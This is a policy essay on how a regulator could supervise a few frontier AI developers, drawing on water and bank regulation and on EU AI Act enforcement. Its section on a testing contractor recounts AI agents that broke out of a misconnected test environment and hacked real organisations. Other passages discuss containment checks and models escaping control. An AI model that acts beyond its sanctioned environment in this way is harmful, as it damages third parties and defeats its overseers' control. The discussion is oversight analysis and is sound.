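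METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, and a government supervisor would have to keep the same secrets, but it could show the evidence to a second agency or a court.

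Earlier negotiations over the embedded teams had stalled over the same problem. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Anthropic's position appeared to soften within days. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent anyone from comparing the two developers from the inside.

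It will be hard to tell whether any of this makes the companies safer. Both volunteered, so they may differ from developers that did not, and both were already under pressure to change. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI's safeguards improve next year, the lawsuit might be as much of a reason as the evaluators.

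A regulator with legal powers could run a fairer test by sending its first teams to developers in random order. It could plant the same violations at every developer before and after each team arrived, and see whether the monitors caught more of them. With only ten firms, the result would be imprecise, and it would still cover small failures rather than catastrophes, but the banking studies were also limited to small failures.

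## What a regulator can learn by comparing ten firms

A regulator who studies only one developer can learn what it does, but not how much better it could do. Suppose the developer's monitoring systems catch half of the violations that testers plant, and its engineers say that nobody could catch more. The regulator would find it hard to contradict them. If she also oversees nine rivals that each catch four-fifths, she can ask what those rivals do differently.

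### Judging each firm by the others

Economists developed the idea of comparing firms as a way to regulate monopolies. A regulator who sets a water company's prices has to decide what the service should cost, but the company knows far more about that than she does. If she lets it charge whatever it spends, it has little reason to spend less. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of similar firms instead of its own.

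Ten identical water companies might each spend £100 a year per household when better management could cut that to £90. If prices follow a company's own costs, a company that cuts its spending to £90 may charge only £90 and gains nothing. Under yardstick competition, it may charge the average cost of the other nine, which is still £100, so it keeps £10 per household. The others have the same incentive. Once all ten have cut their costs, households pay £90, and a company that went back to spending £100 would lose £10 per household. The regulator doesn't need to know beforehand that £90 is possible. Shleifer compares the scheme to Medicare, the American public health insurer, which pays hospitals a set rate for each type of case.

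An AI regulator wouldn't set prices, but she could hold developers to what their rivals have shown to be feasible. She would face the same problems as a price regulator, the first being that some firms are too different to compare. A water company that serves scattered villages needs more pipe per household than one that serves a city, so a price based on the average cost of nine city companies could bankrupt it however well it was run. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences that the regulator can observe, but ten firms provide little data for doing so. If she estimates an average and adjusts for four differences, she is estimating five numbers from ten observations, which leaves little data for judging how well any firm is managed. AI developers also differ in ways that complicate comparison. One that publishes its models' weights cannot watch for misuse as closely as one that runs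 every copy on its own servers, so their misuse figures mean different things.

Firms can also undermine the comparison by coordinating. If all ten water companies secretly agree to keep spending £100, they can all keep charging £100, and the regulator will see nothing unusual. Each would be tempted to cut its own costs in secret, but ten firms can monitor one another more easily than a thousand can. AI developers have legitimate reasons to meet and agree on common safety tests, and an official may struggle to tell whether they have agreed on the best practice or on the minimum they will all accept.

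Comparing the ten firms can mislead a regulator even if they haven't colluded. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, their results will look alike and the fault will look normal.

### Too few firms to rank by accidents

Suppose each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident every year. The regulator should expect an average of one incident a year, with a 35 per cent chance of seeing none in any given year. After five years, about six of the developers will have clean records and about four will not, even though all ten are equally safe, so ranking them by their records would mostly reflect luck.

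Real differences between developers are also hard to detect. If one developer has a 20 per cent chance of an incident each year and the others have a 10 per cent chance, the riskier developer still has a 33 per cent chance of going five years without one. The regulator would need about 70 years of records to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference).

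Chemical inspectors with thousands of sites can compare incident counts, one of the most common ways of learning which precautions work, but a regulator with only ten firms can't. Suppose half of 3,000 chemical sites have an extra alarm that lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 12 per cent to 8 per cent. The inspectors would count about 120 incidents a year at the sites with the alarm and 180 at the others, a gap too wide to be chance. If five AI developers had a similar safeguard and five did not, the expected numbers would be 0.4 and 0.6, too few to show whether the safeguard worked.

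A regulator can compare ten firms without waiting for an accident, and ten are few enough to study properly. She can find out which of them test a model before their own staff start using it, who has the authority to stop a release, and how long a warning takes to reach the board. But she can't tell from the comparison whether the usual practice is good enough, since nine of the firms may have adopted it because it is cheap.

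### Water companies in England and Wales

Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, has relied on comparing companies for about three decades. It oversees fewer than twenty regional monopolies, and every five years it sets how much each may collect from customers in its Price Review, based mainly on past spending and industry benchmarks. Under merger law, when two water companies want to merge, the competition authority considers whether losing one would make it harder for Ofwat to compare the rest. A merger between two of ten AI developers would harm comparison more, because each developer is a tenth of the regulator's sample.

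In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review, concluded that Ofwat had not balanced its benchmarks with enough judgement about individual companies. Witnesses said that Ofwat's "theoretical" style of regulation showed little understanding of each company's circumstances and had led to underinvestment. The consultancy Grant Thornton's summary, *Independent Water Commission*, lists differences between companies that a single benchmark can miss, including geography, demography and history. Much of this criticism came from the water companies, which gain if Ofwat lets them charge more, but the commission accepted much of it.

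Two of its findings matter for AI. Ofwat had based maintenance allowances on past spending, so if companies had spent too little on their pipes, the next allowance could be too low as well. If every company replaces half as much pipe as it should, that will look normal in the benchmark. Ofwat also rewarded companies whose business plans came close to its own view of what they should spend. The Independent Water Commission thought this discouraged companies from admitting what they needed, and recommended scrapping the reward. AI developers could similarly learn to write safety frameworks to match what the regulator hopes to read.

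The commission wanted Ofwat's successor to keep using benchmarks, which it considered necessary to protect customers from monopolies, and to add a "supervisory approach". Teams with a mix of skills would each get to know a particular company, call on central specialists when needed, and use their judgement to balance the statistical models. A small unit might check that the teams were treating companies consistently. The regulator would also need flexible pay scales to keep good engineers and financial experts. The proposal is close to how the New York Fed organises its teams, which may reflect the background of the review's leader.

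On the day the report came out, the environment secretary accepted five of its recommendations and confirmed that a single new regulator would replace Ofwat. He promised a white paper that autumn and then a bill, according to *A change in course for the water industry*, a note by the law firm CMS.

Ofwat regulated only a small number of companies for decades, yet many of the people who dealt with it found it too desk-based. A regulator with few firms still has to assign people to get to know each one. It is less certain that company teams would have prevented the underinvestment, because the commission relied largely on the views of people in and around the industry, and nobody had tried using such teams.

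### How bank supervisors compare

Bank supervisors already assign a dedicated team to each bank and also compare banks with one another. In a horizontal review, one group of specialists asks every bank the same questions at about the same time, for example about how it estimates losses on property loans, and reads all the answers. If nine banks expect to lose 4 to 6 per cent on a certain type of loan and the tenth expects 1 per cent, the tenth may have unusually reliable borrowers or a bad model. The comparison doesn't settle which, but the supervisors assigned to that bank then know what to investigate.

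A stress test goes further by applying the same hypothetical scenario to every bank. The Federal Reserve writes the scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, collects detailed data on each bank's loans, and estimates the losses with its own models. If the legal minimum for capital is 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a bank that starts with 12 per cent and loses 5 points passes with 7, while one that starts with 9 and loses 6 fails with 3. Because the Fed uses the same scenario and models for both, neither bank can pass by making more optimistic assumptions.

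American regulators first ran stress tests on a large scale in 2009, when they tested the nineteen biggest bank holding companies and found, without waiting for any to fail, that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. A stress test in effect replaces a rare outcome with one that the regulator can produce at will, which largely avoids the problem of having few cases to learn from.

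Comparing firms on the same test doesn't prevent shared errors, because they may all pass a test for the wrong danger. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. They rose steeply instead, and the resulting bond losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank the next year. The bank was not yet due for its first stress test, but the 2022 scenario would not have exposed its main weakness anyway.

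### Comparing developers' plans and models

Outsiders have begun to make similar comparisons in AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve published safety frameworks for nine elements. Twenty companies had promised to publish a framework, but eight had none to compare. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. Each of the other six elements is missing from at least one framework.

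| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability levels that call for new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

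Five of the twelve companies are probably covered by the American state laws. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine elements and xAI had six. Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the other four each cover some danger from AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control. A supervisor could find these gaps in an afternoon and ask xAI and Meta to explain them.

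The wording of the thresholds is harder to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures a model's help against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic asks whether the model significantly helps people with basic technical training. Two developers could therefore get the same test results and reach different conclusions about whether their models had crossed the threshold.

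A comparison of documents also goes out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since updated it to version 3.4. A company may promise a test in its framework, but only someone with access to the company can check whether anyone ran it.

Comparing models is more like running a stress test. Britain's AI Security Institute runs different firms' models through the same simulated attacks, including the 32-step one on a corporate network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete such an attack, and that it succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, according to Digital Today. If each developer had tested its model on a network of its own design, the results would not have shown which model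 was ahead.

Testers can also repeat these runs, so ten models can produce hundreds of results, while ten firms might produce a single incident. But the results show only how dangerous a model would be if misused. A supervisor most needs to know how well the developer keeps the model under control, which is what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a security company, tests the hacking skills of AI models for several leading developers. In 2026 it mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and models meant to attack imaginary targets broke into real organisations.

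After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three such incidents, all at Irregular. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only the week before it published its findings on July 30, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," a former Pentagon AI official told them.

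OpenAI (2026) published its own disclosure on August 4, and Meta followed the next day, as ARY News' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports. Google said nothing until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about three intrusions that occurred in May. Irregular had told Google about them in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

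Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures involving four developers to one underlying fault in one test scenario. A regulator who only counted incidents might have concluded instead that each developer had become careless. The numbers alone would have been a reason to suspect a common cause. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of an incident in a year, the chance that four or more have one that year is only about 1.3 per cent. But someone has to see all four cases to notice the pattern.

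No one supervised all these developers, so we can only infer whether a supervisor would have noticed sooner. Between April and late July, she would have learned nothing from comparing the developers' incident reports, because none of them knew that anything had happened. Reading samples of test records would hardly have helped either. Anthropic found one incident for every 47,000 runs it reviewed, so if she had read 1,000 runs at random, she would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. She could not have relied on the victims to complain, because two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not detected the intrusion themselves.

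Her best chance would have been a horizontal review of how developers contain dangerous tests. If she had asked each developer who ran its tests, she would have heard Irregular's name several times and had good reason to inspect its setup first. Checking whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet is much easier than reading thousands of records. She might then have found the fault in the spring, but only if she had picked this subject before any incident drew attention to it, which would have taken some luck with ten firms and dozens of possible subjects.

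The case for a supervisor is stronger from late July. Once Anthropic had reported its findings, she could have asked the other nine developers that day whether they used the same contractor. The government could have gained a complete list, though the developers would have gained little, since Irregular says it notified all of them in late July. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company would not tell him whether other clients were affected. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the company's later account still gave no total. The public learned of Google's case fifty days after Anthropic's. Google says it informed federal authorities, so some officials may have known earlier.

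The developers also disagreed about what they should disclose to the public. Anthropic published its findings, while Google argued that its case did not require disclosure, because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised the systems were real. A supervisor who saw both cases could have set one disclosure standard for all the developers.

Dedicated teams alone would not have been enough. Each team would have seen a contractor let down one developer, and might have put it down to bad luck. Someone has to compare the teams' findings, as the specialists in a horizontal review do. The supervisor would also need authority over companies that aren't AI developers. Since 1962, American bank regulators have been able to examine firms that provide services to banks, but the state AI laws place their duties on developers.

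Bringing the testing inside government would not be enough either. OpenAI's August statement described incidents at two outside testers, and Willison (2026) notes in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the second was Britain's AI Security Institute. A public body that runs every developer's models through one test environment makes their results easier to compare, but a mistake in that environment could affect all ten at once.

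## Whether enforcement against a few firms is cheap

A supervisor who finds that one developer contains its dangerous tests less well than its rivals still has to get that developer to improve. If its managers agree, one meeting may be enough. If they refuse, she has to find evidence that the developer broke the law, prove it through a formal procedure, impose a fine or an order, and defend her decision in court. Supervising only a few firms makes some of this work much cheaper, but the rest costs about the same.

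The clearest saving is in finding breaches. Suppose reading a firm's safety plan and following up on it costs $50,000 a year. Checking ten firms would then cost $500,000 a year, and checking 3,000 chemical sites at the same rate would cost $150 million. The cost of proving a breach depends on how many cases the regulator brings and how hard the firms fight. A small chemical plant that lacks a required alarm will usually pay a modest fine and install one. A developer with billions in revenue can put more lawyers on a case than the regulator employs, and has good reason to if the outcome will bind it for years. A single contested case costing $5 million would match the cost of checking all ten firms for ten years.

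### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office depended on developers' goodwill until August 2026. That May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet led to access.

Since August 2 the office has had three powers, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents leave questions unanswered or its scientific panel warns of a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the EU market. If the developer offers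 commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

The detailed rules for evaluations, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), came into force on August 10. Evaluators can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, so that the developer cannot learn which tests to prepare for. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have much narrower access.

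The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text in force, on the Commission's *Article 101* page, sets the same 3 per cent limit for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding the evidence. Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, gave a lower limit of 1 per cent for those offences.

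Proving a breach takes longer. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the developer asks to see the file, officials must identify the documents that contain other companies' secrets and decide which outside lawyers and experts may read them. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but any step in its investigation interrupts that period. Having few firms to supervise doesn't reduce these duties, although a team that already knows the developer should understand the evidence faster.

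In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It could, for example, keep a model off the market if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach and sees a risk of serious harm.

The office treats technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks are cheap when a few officials can hold them with every leading developer, but they put little pressure on a developer that believes the office will never go further.

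### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on August 26, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests.

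One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. It included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The other set went to the 30 or more companies that had not published a summary of their training data, and also covered how they comply with copyright law.

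The August requests were binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". They went to model providers, and under the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a model provider "shall supply the information requested" and the Commission can fine one that doesn't. The rules for models have no optional requests, unlike the Act's separate rules for AI systems (products built on models). According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request under the rules for systems, but it risks a fine if it chooses to answer and misleads the Commission.

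In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's account of the report. The Commission may not have opened formal proceedings, since it can use all its powers over model providers before doing so. On October 9 it also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 outside experts to discuss models that had escaped control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

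On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Officials were still analysing the replies to the August requests, and she said an investigation remained possible.

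So three months after its powers began, the office did not know how many incidents had occurred at two well-known companies. Sending a letter to two firms costs almost nothing, but the answer can only be as good as the firms' own records. Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 test runs to find its three cases. The office also hopes to investigate for itself, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

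Even complete answers may not prove a breach. Constantin writes that the incidents happened during testing, and that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority. That argument looks weaker for a model that was already on sale at the time. The Commission would face the same dispute over the law's scope with ten developers as with a thousand, though one court ruling would settle it for all of them.

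### Firms that signed the code and firms that did not

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it.

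The code reduces the office's work because officials can check every signatory against the same list of commitments. Meta, which has not signed, may comply in its own way, but officials then have to judge whether its approach is good enough. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other firms should expect more requests and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take a firm's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

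This division of officials' time is sensible if signing the code is a good sign of careful conduct. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because both companies that received the extra questions in November had signed. With about ten developers to watch, the office would have time to question the signatories as closely as Meta, and it would need to rely on trust only if the list were much longer.

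### Seventy officials and many kinds of risk

A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, slightly fewer than Agence Europe reported. Together, the two teams most involved in enforcing the rules for models have just over 70 people.

The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the new staff as already joining the office, but the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If the budget pays for all the posts and the office fills them, the office will have about 110 people for this work, well short of the 160 that one think tank recommends by 2030.

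Enforcement proceedings could quickly occupy most of such a staff. If each contested case took ten people two years, seven simultaneous cases would leave only two people across the two teams to read what the other developers send in.

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. SaferAI had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Touzet counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, though that figure probably covers only the compliance team. She suggested starting with risks such as cyberattacks instead of waiting for a major incident. An hour of an official's time is likely to prevent the most harm at the most capable developers, because their models would be the first to have any new dangerous skill.

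Concentrating enforcement this way could leave other risks unwatched. Touzet herself warned against neglecting biological weapons and loss of control merely because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot". The AI Office must also deal with harms that don't require a frontier model. For example, an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the ban. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 7 per cent of turnover, more than twice the limit for a frontier developer that ignores a catastrophic risk.

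The office can reduce this conflict by putting more effort into some duties than others. An official can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data without access to the company, so the office could send similar letters to 30 companies with little work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could alert it to problems at firms that no official is monitoring, though someone still has to read the complaints.

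Outside experts could help too, but the EU has few to choose from, and those best able to examine a developer may have ties that count against their appointment. Before the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts that person has had with developers in at least the previous twelve months. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Commission's scientific panel, leads Apollo Research, which is an embedded evaluator at OpenAI.

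### What happened under the EU's platform laws

The Commission already enforces two other laws that bind a short list of large firms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a handful of dominant technology companies may treat competitors. The table shows how long five of the best-known cases under these laws took.

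| Company | Law | Proceedings opened | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million |
| Meta | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million |
| Google | DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million |

The fastest of these cases took thirteen months and the slowest twenty-eight. The decision on X covered only some of the original complaints. If an AI case took as long, the developer might have replaced the model several times before the Commission reached a decision.

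Under the DSA, the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but has fined only X, AliExpress and Temu, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants platforms to improve rather than to collect fines for their own sake.

The number of fines understates what the Commission has achieved. It closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. Google had begun testing changes to its search results and app store before it was fined, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova's summary of the July decisions. AliExpress had until October 20 to submit a plan for complying with the law. Settlements and plans like these are easier to check when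 there are few firms, because the same officials can follow up with each company.

Apple, Meta and X all challenged their fines in the EU's courts, which can take years to rule. AI developers can also challenge fines under the AI Act. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the developer.

The Commission has also had to defend its decisions against the American government. The White House called the fines on Apple and Meta a form of extortion. A few weeks after the decision on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States. When the Commission fined Google in July 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay "a very big price", as Soares reported.

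Supervising only a few developers probably provokes more political pressure from abroad. A fine on one of thousands of chemical plants seldom interests a foreign president, but most of the developers that an AI regulator would watch closely are American, famous and important to their government. The threats have not stopped the Commission, which imposed its largest fine in the table after several of them. They may still have made it slower or more lenient, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

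### Fines large enough to matter

The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of that turnover. New York's will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A state would have to prove 600 violations at $1 million each to match the EU's maximum.

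If a developer could save $50 million by skipping a safety measure, a $600 million fine would make skipping it unprofitable on average once the chance of being fined exceeded about 8 per cent. With a $1 million fine, skipping the measure would be profitable even if the developer were sure to be caught. The developer might still fear a lawsuit, because a public finding against it could drive away customers or prompt lawmakers to write a harsher law.

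However, the Commission seldom imposes the maximum fine. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites the fines on Apple and Meta as proof that the Commission is willing to punish large firms, but each came to roughly 0.15 per cent. At that rate, the developer with $20 billion in turnover would pay $30 million and keep $20 million of the $50 million it saved by skipping the measure.

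Small penalties make enforcement cheaper because a developer has less reason to fight them. It may well pay a $1 million fine rather than spend $5 million on lawyers, but it would be foolish not to contest a $600 million fine. A regulator that wants its fines to deter large developers should therefore expect expensive cases, even if it brings very few.

An order to withdraw a model could deter a developer more than a fine. If a developer had a turnover of $20 billion and earned a fifth of it from EU customers, losing them all would cost it about $333 million a month, which would exceed the maximum fine in under two months. The Commission can order a withdrawal much faster than it can impose a fine if it uses interim measures. But the order would also harm hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, and the developer would probably go to court immediately.

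### Charging the firms for their supervision

A regulator that supervises a few rich firms can ask them to pay part of the cost of enforcement. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income.

The same formula would raise little from AI developers. A developer with $20 billion in turnover and $2 billion in profit would pay at most $1 million a year. That would cover two supervisors at $500,000 each, but close supervision would need 15 or 20. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however much work it caused for supervisors. A fee based on revenue, or on the hours that officials spend on each firm, would avoid both problems.

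Companies challenge fees as well as fines. Meta and TikTok sued the Commission over how it calculated their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake. The AI Act has no comparable yearly charge for model providers, so the AI Office's 38 extra posts depend on the EU budget.

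## What to do about developers outside close supervision

Even a well-funded regulator will not have a dedicated team for every developer, and the developers without one may soon have models as dangerous as those it watches closely today. A government can reach some of these developers more easily than others. A domestic company half a year behind the leaders has offices that officials can visit and customers it could lose. A foreign developer that publishes its weights may have customers in the country but no staff there. Someone who downloads those weights, trains the model a little further and posts the result under a pseudonym may be impossible to find.

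### Dividing 160 officials among forty firms

A regulator could sort developers into tiers, supervising the leaders closely and requiring standard reports from the rest. Suppose it has 160 supervisors, the number Pour Demain recommends for the EU, and 40 developers to oversee. If it divides its supervisors equally, each developer gets four. If it assigns 14 to each of the eight leading developers, it has 48 left for the other 32, or 1.5 each.

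A team of fourteen could supervise a developer almost as closely as the largest banks are supervised. One or two people could read a developer's standard reports, compare them with other firms' and ask about anything odd, but they could seldom interview engineers or rerun tests. Supervisors could therefore still compare firms in the lower tier, and 32 more reports would give them a better picture of normal practice. But the lower tier would lose most of the benefits of having officials who know each firm and fit their demands to it.

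The EU already regulates general-purpose models in tiers, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 operations of training compute and lighter duties from around 10^23. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might exceed it. The AI Office can save time by dealing with many firms together, and in February 2026 it set up a taskforce for the 29 signatories of its code of practice, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

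The EU's upper tier also depends partly on how advanced other models are. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this standard will rise over time. A new model that only matches the best of two years ago might therefore avoid the heavier duties. The developer must comply while the Commission considers its argument, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

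Tiers work best for the domestic company, because officials can check its reports and move it to a higher tier when necessary. Officials can require the same reports from a foreign developer, but will find them harder to verify, and the pseudonymous modifier will not send any.

### How Silicon Valley Bank changed tiers

A lightly supervised firm can grow faster than its regulator can adapt. Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve had planned to supervise banks more strictly once they reached $50 billion, but in 2018 it raised the threshold to $100 billion to match a new law. The Fed's own review of the bank's failure found that this change delayed stricter supervision by at least three years.

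The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that about three examiners worked on the bank full-time in the lighter tier, with others joining for particular examinations. They planned their work with a tool designed for small community banks, and the tool recommended spending only 50 hours a year on liquidity. Total supervisory hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, partly because the Fed cancelled five examinations during the pandemic. In 2022, under the stricter tier, the total was 24,719.

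If one person works 1,700 hours a year, the bank had the full-time attention of about four people in 2020 and 14 to 15 in 2022. These numbers are close to the four officials each developer would get if all 160 were shared equally, and the 14 it would get in the upper tier.

The supervisors noticed many of the bank's problems:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Funding came mainly from venture capital and private equity firms, whose deposits could leave quickly | Demanded better liquidity management, but rated liquidity "strong" |
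| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing risk management | Rated the bank "satisfactory" overall |
| November 2021 | Stress tests and emergency funding plans were weak | Issued six findings, all still open when the bank failed |
| June 2022 | The bank had some of the largest unrealised losses on its investments | The Fed's surveillance staff put its parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | The board and risk managers were ineffective | Downgraded the bank and planned an enforcement agreement |
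| November 2022 | Its models of interest-rate risk were unreliable | Planned a further downgrade for early 2023 |

Depositors tried to withdraw about $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank before the Fed had issued either the agreement or the second downgrade.

The change of tier slowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. They could have prepared the bank for stricter rules before it reached $100 billion in assets, but the Fed's leaders worried that supervisors would impose those rules early. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the committee that compared large banks first discussed Silicon Valley Bank in May 2021, when it was already joining the stricter tier.

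Staffing took even longer. In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people to bring the team to 20. Washington approved the last of these posts in June, but the team was still adding key members in August 2022, seventeen months after the request. It had 15 full-time employees that December.

The new supervisors also hesitated to contradict the old ones. In autumn 2021 they considered downgrading the bank for poor management, but their colleagues had called it satisfactory only months before. So they delayed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence, and issued the downgrade in August 2022.

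The tiers were only part of the problem. Fed staff wrote the bank's post-mortem in under seven weeks and with hindsight, as they acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023). *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a response from the American Action Forum, a think tank, blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises more than the 2018 reforms. Those rises caused the losses, but they don't explain why the new team took so long to form. The inspector general, who had several more months to investigate, also concluded that the Fed had handled the transition badly.

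In the Federal Reserve (2023) report, Michael Barr, who led the review, called for more continuity between the tiers. The Federal Reserve OIG recommended involving large-bank supervisors earlier, perhaps through joint reviews, and setting a timeline for forming the new team.

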